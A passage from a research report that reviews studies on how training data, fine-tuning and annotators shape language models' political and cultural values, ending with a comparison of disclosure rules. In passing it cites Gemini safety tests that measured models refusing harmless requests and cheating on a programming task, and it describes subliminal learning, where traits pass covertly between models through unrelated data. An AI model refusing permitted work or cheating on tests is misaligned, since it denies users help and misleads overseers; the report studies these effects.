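| OLMo 3, later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| OLMo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

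Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in pre-training data, and the highest ratios were in post-training data.

The labels were fairly accurate. On news articles that people had already rated, they identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On documents from OLMo 3's corpus, the figures were 81% and 89%. The labels missed left-leaning text more often, so the real imbalance could be larger.

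There could also be errors in the other direction. Over 90% of the documents in each corpus were neutral, so if the software labeled even one neutral page in 100 as left-leaning, those pages would make up about a quarter of the documents labeled left-leaning in OLMo 3's main corpus. A rougher check, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also found more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. In Falcon2's corpus, 1.34% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.22% from right-leaning ones, although 74 of the 94 outlets on the list leaned left.

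Ceron and colleagues then measured stances on eight policies, including a larger welfare state, stricter limits on migration and more environmental protection. For each policy, they calculated

stance of the data = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support it and 100 oppose it, the stance is 200 / 400 = 0.5.

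The test of the models' stances used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each model responded to every statement 30 times in each of 72 combinations of wording and instructions, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

The models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data, at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. That average covers seven pairings of a model with a dataset, five of which involve versions of OLMo 3. Falcon2's correlation was also 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable.

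### What a correlation over eight issues can show

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. The plausible range for Falcon2's correlation is 0.46 (moderate) to 0.98 (almost perfect).

A correlation also measures whether two sets of stances follow the same pattern, not whether they are equally strong. If a corpus has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model has stances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the model's stances are much stronger.

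The choice of issues makes a high correlation easier to get. People on the left usually support some of the eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, and oppose others, such as stricter limits on migration. Almost any left-leaning model will therefore correlate with almost any left-leaning corpus, and the correlation may show little more than that both the models and the data lean left.

Nor can the correlation link a model's opinions to its own corpus in particular. The four pre-training datasets are very similar to each other in their stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. Suppose a model's correlation with corpus A is 0.88, and corpus A's correlation with corpus B is 0.96. The model's correlation with B must then be at least

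0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.71,

even if the model never saw a page of B.

The result is still useful because if models had leaned right after training on left-leaning text, it would be hard to argue that pre-training data shapes their politics. OLMo 3 also leaned the same way before and after post-training, so post-training can't be the only source of the lean. But Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the model.

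Another approach is to look for training documents that resemble a model's answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) did this for the moral reasoning of OLMo 2, an earlier version of the same model, using software that searches the training data for phrases from an answer. Most matches were in pre-training data, especially web pages. Answers in languages other than English matched different parts of the data, including more from later training stages. However, a phrase can match because of its style. Later training data contains many step-by-step explanations, so it may resemble the way a model explains a moral judgment even if the model learned the judgment elsewhere.

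### Adding text to see whether the answers change

Researchers can better test whether training data affects a model's values by training the model on additional text and comparing its answers before and after. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), training small, early language models on partisan news and social media. Ceron and colleagues summarize this and similar work as showing that a model's political leaning can be changed slightly.

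Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a more informative experiment, because they compared different kinds of text in the same language. They started with Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
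- other news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates
- ordinary Chinese web pages, excluding any that closely matched known state-coordinated text

Every version then had the same post-training in English. The researchers gave each version 144 prompts in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. An AI judge decided whether each answer was more favorable to the government than the original model's answer. If the additional text had made no difference, the judge would have rated the new version's answer more favorable about half the time.

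After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favorable answers almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages said it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

This is good evidence that the content of pre-training text can change a model's political answers. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much. The experiment may exaggerate the effect the same text would have in a normal corpus, because the model was trained on the Chinese documents last and models tend to retain recent material better. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they don't know how closely their training setup resembles how companies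 train commercial models.

In this experiment, adding ordinary web pages comes closest to simply raising a language's share of the training data. The pages had some effect, but less than the scripted news did. Language alone may not explain even this smaller effect, since the researchers could identify only some of the text that the Chinese government had influenced.

Such text is common in real training data. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, and found that 1.64% of its documents closely matched state-coordinated media. These matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents mentioning particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other sites had copied the text. Even a full list of websites,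 which developers have so far left out of their EU summaries, would therefore not reveal most of this text.

Commercial models show a pattern consistent with the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75% of the time for questions about China and about half the time for other questions. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models answering in the local language were more favorable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

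These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training data, since people who write in a language might write more positively about their government for reasons other than state control. But they make it less likely that the experiment's result is limited to one small model.

Two corpora with the same share of each language could have very different effects on a model's opinions. Li and colleagues found that Russian and Ukrainian state media writing in English take opposite positions on Crimea. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer removed Russian state propaganda from its corpus. It points out that Russian law effectively criminalizes public disagreement with the government's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on the subject are disproportionately likely to take that position. Removing such pages could change the balance of opinion in a corpus while hardly changing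 the amount of Russian in it.

### Models built for India

If the share of each language in the training data determined a model's values, models trained on more Hindi should give answers closer to those of Indians. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models made for Indian languages and six global ones, using the map of cultural values described in section 7 and 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. When the researchers asked the questions in English without naming a country, all six Indian models were farther from India on the map than the United States was.

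For the survey questions, the researchers calculated

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US),

so that −1 means fully American and 1 means fully Indian. No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, had a lean of −0.22, which was more American than Mistral 3.1, the global model it was built on.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 30% of people said it would be very good and 17% said very bad, compared with 4% and 63% in the United States. Sarvam-M assigned 98% probability to "very bad". Many people would prefer that answer, but it doesn't match the spread of opinion in India, or even in the United States.

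Agarwal and colleagues still treat pre-training data as important. They blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially in pre-training. Several of the Indian models began as global models already trained on a huge, mostly Western corpus, and their developers added Indian text afterwards. On this view, the developers added too little Indian text and added it too late.

But the scripted Chinese articles were also added late in training, and a few thousand of them were enough to change Llama 2's answers. This may be because they repeated the same phrases and positions, while a large collection of Indian text includes views that conflict with each other. Waight and colleagues likewise expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is rare in the training data.

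The two studies also measured different things. Waight and colleagues looked for any movement away from the original model, while Agarwal and colleagues looked for closeness to a population. A model could move noticeably towards Indian opinion and still be closer to American opinion. But Sarvam-M moved the other way, so the difference in measures can't explain every result.

### Does it matter where a model comes from?

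Rystrøm and colleagues asked six Google and OpenAI models to imagine survey replies in four languages (section 7). They included Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country. A model answering in Danish should resemble Danes if its values came from pre-training text, and Americans if they came from post-training, which is mostly in English.

Neither explanation fit all the languages. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Among OpenAI's models, those that were better at Dutch matched Dutch values less well. The best correlation between a model's answers and a population's was only about 0.4.

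The study is only indirect evidence about training data, because the researchers measured how well models performed in a language rather than how much of their training data was in that language. A larger model can be better at Danish than a smaller one even if Danish text makes up no more of its training data.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared Gemma 3 from the United States, Bielik v3 from Poland and Qwen3 from China. Each model answered survey questions as 63 types of person from the three countries, defined by sex, age and education. The study measured how far each model's answers would have to move along the response scale to match real people's, as a share of the largest possible distance.

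None of the models did best on its home country. Qwen3 had the worst score in the comparison, 0.436, when it answered as Chinese people. But Qwen3 was the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) compared with 11 and 12 billion for the other two. Bielik doesn't isolate the effect of Polish data, because its developers built it on a French model. Asking a model to imitate an elderly Chinese woman tests how well it can reproduce her views, not which values it expresses by default.

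There is less evidence on Arabic. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) compared GPT-4 with Falcon3, a model built in Abu Dhabi and trained partly on Arabic text. An AI judge scored 280 conversations from 0 to 3 on how far they treated the Middle East as passive, exotic or in need of Western explanation. Falcon3 scored higher (2.18) than GPT-4 (1.73), so local development did not prevent the problem. However, Falcon3 is a small model, and the test measured how models describe the region, not whether they share its people's values.

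Other comparisons find that models resemble their makers' countries. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared models' answers about political figures and found regional differences that largely followed the regions' main languages. Shahid cites a study by Fenech-Borg and colleagues in which GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model, each reflected the dominant cultural norms of its home country. Shahid suggests that a model's origin matters only when its data is largely separate from Western text, which is unlikely for any model that works well in English. That could explain why the Chinese models in section 1 share the Western tilt.

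Regulation makes such comparisons harder to interpret. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese law requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese model and an American model could therefore answer questions about the Chinese government differently even if they were pre-trained on the same data. The law is less likely to affect a model's career advice to a newly married woman.

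### Which studies changed the data?

Most of the evidence against a strong effect comes from finished models, which differ in size, post-training and much else besides data.

| Study | What differed | Did the researchers change the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Partisan text added to the same models | Yes |
| Waight and colleagues, experiment | Type of Chinese text added to the same model | Yes |
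| Waight and colleagues, commercial models | Language of the question | No |
| Ceron and colleagues | Three model families with different corpora | No, but they measured it |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Indian and global models, including some Indian models and the models they were built on | No, but some developers had |
| Rystrøm and colleagues | Finished models with different language ability | No |
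| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Finished models from three countries | No |
| Shahid | Finished models from two countries | No |

The studies that changed the data found an effect, so the case for some causal influence is stronger than it appears from a simple count of studies. But these studies used concentrated, one-sided text. None of them tested a modest increase in ordinary text from an underrepresented language or region, which is the change a disclosure rule would most likely encourage.

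### When every corpus looks alike

Even if pre-training data has a large effect, publishing its political makeup might not help anyone choose between developers. The four pre-training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined came from different teams with different filters, yet all leaned the same way on all eight issues. A buyer who learned that one corpus had 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one and another had 2.27 would have little reason to expect noticeably different advice from models trained on them.

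Stances on foreign policy and free-market economics, however, were roughly twice as strong in OLMo 3's data as in Falcon2's and Pythia's, so figures for each issue would be more informative than one overall ratio. Commercial developers' datasets that include more licensed or private text might also differ more than these three, which drew heavily on the public web.

If every corpus has the same imbalance, disclosure won't make any developer look worse than its rivals. It could still embarrass the whole industry or help a developer that wants to be different.

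Language shares would probably vary more between developers, since some focus on one country and others cover a thousand languages. So the figures that best distinguish developers may be those less closely related to values.

### How much would more text in a language help?

No study covered here reliably estimates how much changing language shares alone would affect the values of a large general-purpose model. The most reasonable guess is that the effect would be small. If a developer raised Hindi from 1% to 2% of its corpus, the change in the model's advice on family disputes would probably be too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the question. A much larger increase might have a visible effect, especially if the new text was written by Indians about their own lives rather than translated from English.

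The effect would probably also depend on the language of the question. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted Chinese news changed answers most in Chinese and less in other languages, including English. More Hindi text might therefore change the advice a model gives in Hindi but have little effect on the advice it gives the many Indians who write to it in English.

Researchers could test this by training models from scratch that differ only in their pre-training data. For example, Hindi could make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the corpus, and the Hindi text could be either original writing from India or translations of American web pages. That makes six mixtures, and training three models on each would show how much results vary by chance. All 18 models would need the same size, total amount of text and post-training.

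The researchers would then ask the models for advice on everyday dilemmas in Hindi and English and have people in India judge the replies. If either kind of Hindi text moved the models closer to Indian values, language shares would be worth publishing on their own. If only original Indian writing had that effect, a disclosure rule would need to cover where the text came from. If neither had any effect, pre-training shares would be the wrong thing to disclose.

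Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive to train many large models on different data mixtures. Small models are much cheaper, and FineWeb2 trained many of them to choose its language filters. Results from small models might not hold for the largest ones, but AI companies could check a few of the mixtures at a larger scale.

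## How much do post-training data and annotators shape a model's values?

Post-training can change a model's stances quickly and greatly, even though it uses a tiny fraction of the data that pre-training does. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning seem to have the most influence. Annotators' backgrounds affect how they rate answers, but the effect on the finished model looks small in the one experiment covered here that isolated it. Annotators also follow a company's instructions, and AI models now do part of their job.

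### How fine-tuning changes a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances repeatedly during post-training. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an AI model. The creators of both datasets wanted to improve how models follow instructions and had no particular values in mind.

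To track stances, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. The model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%. For each topic and stance, they then calculated

drift = average probability after training − average probability before training.

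When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. This drift came within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the training steps.

Of the examples on the topics tested, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The model moved towards the stances in whichever dataset it was trained on. It became more neutral after training on WildChat. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, its neutrality rose by only 0.01, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

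A table of languages would list both datasets as English and would not show this difference. Even describing WildChat as "conversations with real users" would be misleading, because the users wrote only the questions. The answers that Llama learned to imitate came from another company's model, GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and this is probably why WildChat is neutral.

These were small models, but Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar result for much larger ones. Researchers gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on safety tests that measured, for example, how often they refused harmless requests or cheated on a programming task. The tests didn't cover political or cultural values, and the researchers caution that other model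 families may differ.

### Why preference data often changes less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models further, using preference optimization on two popular datasets. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is a little too strong, because one training method raised support by 0.27 on climate change and 0.18 on immigration. Both increases exceed the 0.15 that the researchers treat as a real effect of Alpaca. But most of the changes were smaller, and none exceeded 0.13 on abortion.

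They blame the lack of a "value gap", a difference in stance between the answer annotators preferred and the one they rejected. Suppose both answers support more immigration, but one is clear and the other rambles. Choosing the clear one teaches the model to write clearly, but not which stance to take on immigration. This fits the finding in section 1 that annotators often had no traditional reply to choose.

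To test the explanation, the researchers had an AI model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers in the other. They then trained the smallest Llama model on this data with three common methods.

| Training method | What limits the change | Change in support for immigration when supporting answers were preferred |
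|---|---|---|
| PPO | A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model | 0.00 |
| SimPO | Training has little further effect once the preferred answer is likelier by a set margin | 0.15 |
| DPO | The method mostly strengthens stances the model already has | 0.53 |

When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards them, and PPO again had almost no effect. PPO allowed larger changes when the researchers weakened its penalty.

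Preference data in which the preferred and rejected responses express clearly different values can change a model's stances a lot or not at all. Even if a developer published every comparison its annotators made, readers couldn't predict the effect without knowing the training method and its settings.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the chat models their developers made from them. Three developers were Western and four were Chinese. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft strays into another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. For each dispute, the model chose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably.

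The researchers used 28 pairs of countries and swapped both the order of the names and the roles, so that a model that always picked the first country would appear neutral. They also kept only the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which the two questions usually produced opposite preferences, as they should if a model really favors one side. The result is a score in log-odds,

log-odds = ln(probability of favoring China / probability of favoring the other country),

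where 0 is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 after it. Since e^2.91 is about 18, the chat model favored China by odds of 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. For the base model, the odds were 0.86 to 1, or about 46%. Bladon and Bent describe this as an 18-fold shift, but 18 is where the odds ended up. They actually rose about 21-fold.

Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference by 56% on the first question and 36% on the second. The model also favored an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland, so it was not just repeating facts about China.

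Qwen is by far the most striking case, though, and the only model that ended up clearly favoring China. All seven models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The forced choice may also exaggerate the bias. When the researchers let Qwen explain its reasoning before answering, its score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices were split almost evenly.

Six of the seven models moved in the direction their developer's nationality would suggest: all three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. This could be chance, because if each model were equally likely to move either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives 0.032, which is below the cutoff, but with only seven models, one large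 shift like Qwen's strongly affects the result.

One of the six, GLM 4 from the Chinese company Zhipu, is also doubtful. Its base version scored −1.47, far from neutral, and may already have had some post-training. Bladon and Bent exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral but still count the model's shift. Without GLM 4, five of six models moved as expected, and the chance of such a split rises to 0.22.

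The title also overstates the study's findings. Bladon and Bent had no information about the annotators, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether any developer intended them. Example answers and ratings are data too, so the study is better evidence for the influence of post-training as a whole than for the influence of people.

### Why base models can still have political stances

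Ceron and colleagues found political stances in most of the base models they tested, which is puzzling if post-training creates a model's biases. Part of the explanation is that Bladon and Bent asked about different things. A base model could lean towards a larger welfare state without favoring either side in a dispute between China and Canada. Bladon and Bent also accept that a base model may have preferences that their multiple-choice test does not bring out.

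The measures differ too. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 50% of its answers, opposes it in 20% and is neutral in 30%. After fine-tuning, it takes sides less often but still leans towards support, with 30% of answers in favour, 10% against and 60% neutral. Bhatia and colleagues would record a large drift of 0.30 towards neutrality. The formula that Ceron and colleagues used for training data ignores neutral texts, so it would show little change in stance, from (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.43 to (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.50.

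Post-training may commonly change how models answer political questions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models on such questions, and all three gave neutral answers more often after post-training. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

Preferences from pre-training can also survive because they influence post-training. Developers often train a reward model, which learns from annotators' comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. The reward model is usually built from a language model, so it already has tendencies before it learns from annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Llama or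 Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". In the team's earlier work, two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Gemma version scored "Love" highest and the Llama version "Freedom".

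The researchers found the same difference in the base models. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 to close. When they also started from Qwen, its gap with the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons. One-word answers are very different from advice about a marriage, so these results don't show how much the difference matters to users. They do suggest that two developers with the same annotators could end up with models that have different values.

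Pre-training therefore seems to give a model its initial tendencies, and post-training can strengthen, weaken or hide them. How much of those tendencies remains depends on the amount of post-training data and whether its examples differ in the values they express.

### Who the annotators are

The best-known figures about annotators are old and come from very small surveys. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 annotators and found that they were more likely to be white and American. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reported on 19 annotators. Of these, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older.

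OpenAI also reported that it could not legally choose contractors by their demographics. Instead, it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. If the same restriction applies elsewhere, publishing a table of annotators' backgrounds could reveal an imbalance that developers can't correct directly, although they could still recruit in more countries.

Developers have published little since then. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) searched Google's reports on its early Gemini models for such details. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it didn't say whether these included preference data. The reports also omitted how Google screened its annotators and how much preference data it collected. The newer EU summaries compared in section 5 add almost nothing.

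Researchers know more about public datasets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one with contributions from more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages, although about half of the data was in English and another 20% in German. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and those workforces may differ considerably from volunteers.

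### Do annotators' backgrounds affect their ratings?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models about subjects of their choice and rate the replies. The models' rankings depended on who was rating. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this difference may come from what people asked about, since a model can be good on one subject and poor on another. The rankings were also noisy, and a random sample of 100 people was too small to identify the best model reliably.

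Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group picking one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, other Americans tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative group of 100 would have picked. A group of 100 white Americans chose well for the population on average but badly for people who weren't white. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was the favorite only 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others.

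A later experiment removed the problem of different subjects by showing everyone answers from the same set. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did, and conservatives rated them over a quarter higher than liberals did.

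These are averages, and people within each group disagreed widely. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was 0.33 to 0.44. A developer who hired ten conservatives could easily get a group whose ratings weren't typical of conservatives, so even an accurate table of annotators' backgrounds would only weakly predict the ratings used to train a model.

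Some ratings may not reflect anyone's values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without having a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This filtering choice had a large effect, and a table of annotators' nationalities or ages would not reveal it.

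### Training models on different groups' ratings

Different ratings matter for value bias only if they produce different models. Ali and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They also varied how they processed ratings from the same raters.

| Change in the training ratings | What was measured | Difference in the model |
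|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Five-point scale instead of two options | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings kept instead of the majority's | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| All ratings kept instead of only unanimous ones | Toxicity | −0.203 |

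The groups differ by 3.5 to 5 percentage points. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance and were consistent across the seven models. But for toxicity, replacing the majority rating with the full set of ratings had more than twice the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's. The last row overstates the importance of disagreement, because raters were unanimous about fewer than 15% of the answers, so a model trained only on those had much less training data.

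The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservatives and Black participants rated the answers higher, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps training on stricter ratings led the models to meet a higher standard. But GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and it might judge emotional awareness more as white and liberal participants do. Human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, which is not quite enough to rule this out for differences of 5 points.

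The experiment is only loosely connected to the biases described in section 1. Toxicity and emotional awareness are not positions on religion or family, and the researchers reported no comparison of models trained on American and German ratings, or on American and Indian ones. Raters from very different cultures might produce larger differences. A commercial developer would also have far more than the 5,475 ratings used here for each quality. The small effects are therefore a reason to doubt that changing who rates the answers would transform a model's values, but they don't settle the question.

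### Annotators' opinions and their instructions

The studies that found differences between groups asked people for their own opinions. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and Zhang and colleagues told the annotators for their five-country dataset to follow their own views rather than a rubric. Companies often ask annotators to follow guidelines instead.

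OpenAI selected InstructGPT's annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI generally wanted at least 75% agreement with its staff on both tasks. It then gave the people it hired written instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes annotators in this role as extensions of the designers, and quotes OpenAI's researchers as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". A Bangladeshi annotator who passed the test and followed the instructions was mostly applying OpenAI researchers' judgment, so a high share of Bangladeshi annotators is poor evidence that a model reflects opinion in Bangladesh.

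Instructions can work against annotators' habits. In its guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluation, OpenAI warned that "football" shouldn't be taken to mean American football. An American annotator who followed this rule would have marked down an answer that seemed natural to them.

Annotators' instructions can also change while the workforce stays the same, and a table of the annotators' backgrounds would not show the change. During training, InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and avoiding harm, but for the final evaluation OpenAI told them to do the reverse for most tasks.

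No experiment described here varied both annotators' backgrounds and their instructions. Researchers could ask annotators in India and the United States to rate the same advice about family disputes, with half of each group following their own opinions and half following a company's guidelines. If the national difference nearly disappeared under the guidelines, publishing the guidelines would be far more useful than publishing the annotators' nationalities. If it persisted, both would be worth publishing. Rules about violence or medical advice probably leave less room for personal judgment than a request to choose the more "respectful" answer to a daughter who wants to leave home.

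### Written principles and AI feedback

Some developers also write down the values they want a model to have. A constitution is a list of principles used in training, often by having an AI model judge answers against it. A model specification, such as the one OpenAI publishes, describes how the developer wants its models to behave. These documents may state positions directly, for example on when a model should stay neutral, so they can be more informative about intended values than any description of annotators.

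Specifications are still statements of intent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that outsiders can't see how OpenAI's specification translates into the data the company collects. A specification might require respect for different cultures while the instructions to annotators give only American examples of respect.

When an AI model rates the responses, the developer may need few annotators or none. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues that this shifts decisions about values away from the people who contribute data and toward the AI judge and whoever writes its instructions. If a developer recruited annotators from 50 countries in proportion to population, but an AI model supplied 95% of the ratings, a table of the annotators would look diverse but describe the source of only 5% of the feedback.

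Developers could try to restore diversity by telling an AI judge to rate answers as a particular kind of person would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. On politeness, the instruction often brought the judges closer to human ratings, but largely because they had been rating politeness too low and the instruction raised their ratings. The judges moved in the direction that the group actually differed from the average for only 5 of the 11 demographic profiles, about what guessing would achieve. A developer that reported simulated annotators from many backgrounds would be reporting very little real diversity.

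Example answers written by AI models raise the same problem, as WildChat and Alpaca show. When one model's answers are used to train another, the people who wrote the first model's training data may also influence the second, but neither developer's list of annotators would include them all. The EU's form asks for the names of models that produced synthetic data, so a complete answer would at least tell researchers which models to examine.

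### Traits that pass through unrelated data

AI-generated data can carry a preference that no reader would notice. In "subliminal learning", a teacher model with some trait produces data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data picks up the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves, say, wolves and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names wolves more often than it did before training. A description of this dataset's languages, regions and viewpoints would be empty because the dataset contains only numbers.

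The effect is fragile, however. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, training raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", followed by a line about being helpful). Without that instruction, the figure was only 12.9%. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. It also disappeared in their main experiments when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

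Other work suggests it may be too early to dismiss the problem. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different designs, while numbers did not. The result for language matters more in practice because most synthetic training data is ordinary language. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can also acquire a trait other than the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original one. Testing only for the teacher's known preferences could therefore miss it.

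Most of these experiments tested preferences such as favorite animals, and they don't show that political or religious values spread between commercial models in this way. A teacher model's openly expressed opinions are a simpler and better-supported explanation for most of what its students learn.

Still, removing the examples that openly display a trait may not remove it from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering Gemini's fine-tuning data this way often worked surprisingly poorly. The traits studied included negative emotion and confusion about dates. If values behave similarly, a developer could respond to criticism by deleting every slanted answer from its fine-tuning data, publish a description that looks much better, and release a model that has barely changed.

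## Which disclosure rule would be most likely to reduce value bias?

A disclosure rule requiring standard output tests would be most likely to reduce value bias. An output test measures a finished model's responses, so developers can't improve the result just by relabeling or repeating some of their training data. However, there is little evidence that pressure on outputs works. The US government has applied a form of this pressure through its purchasing rules, but most leading models still leaned left in several tests over the following year.

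The table compares five rules. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and legal exposure means exposure in American courts.

| What developers must disclose | Specificity | Verifiability | Causal relevance | Ease of gaming | Cost | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and region shares of the corpus | High for language, low for region | Medium | Low | High | Low | Low |
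| Annotators' backgrounds | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
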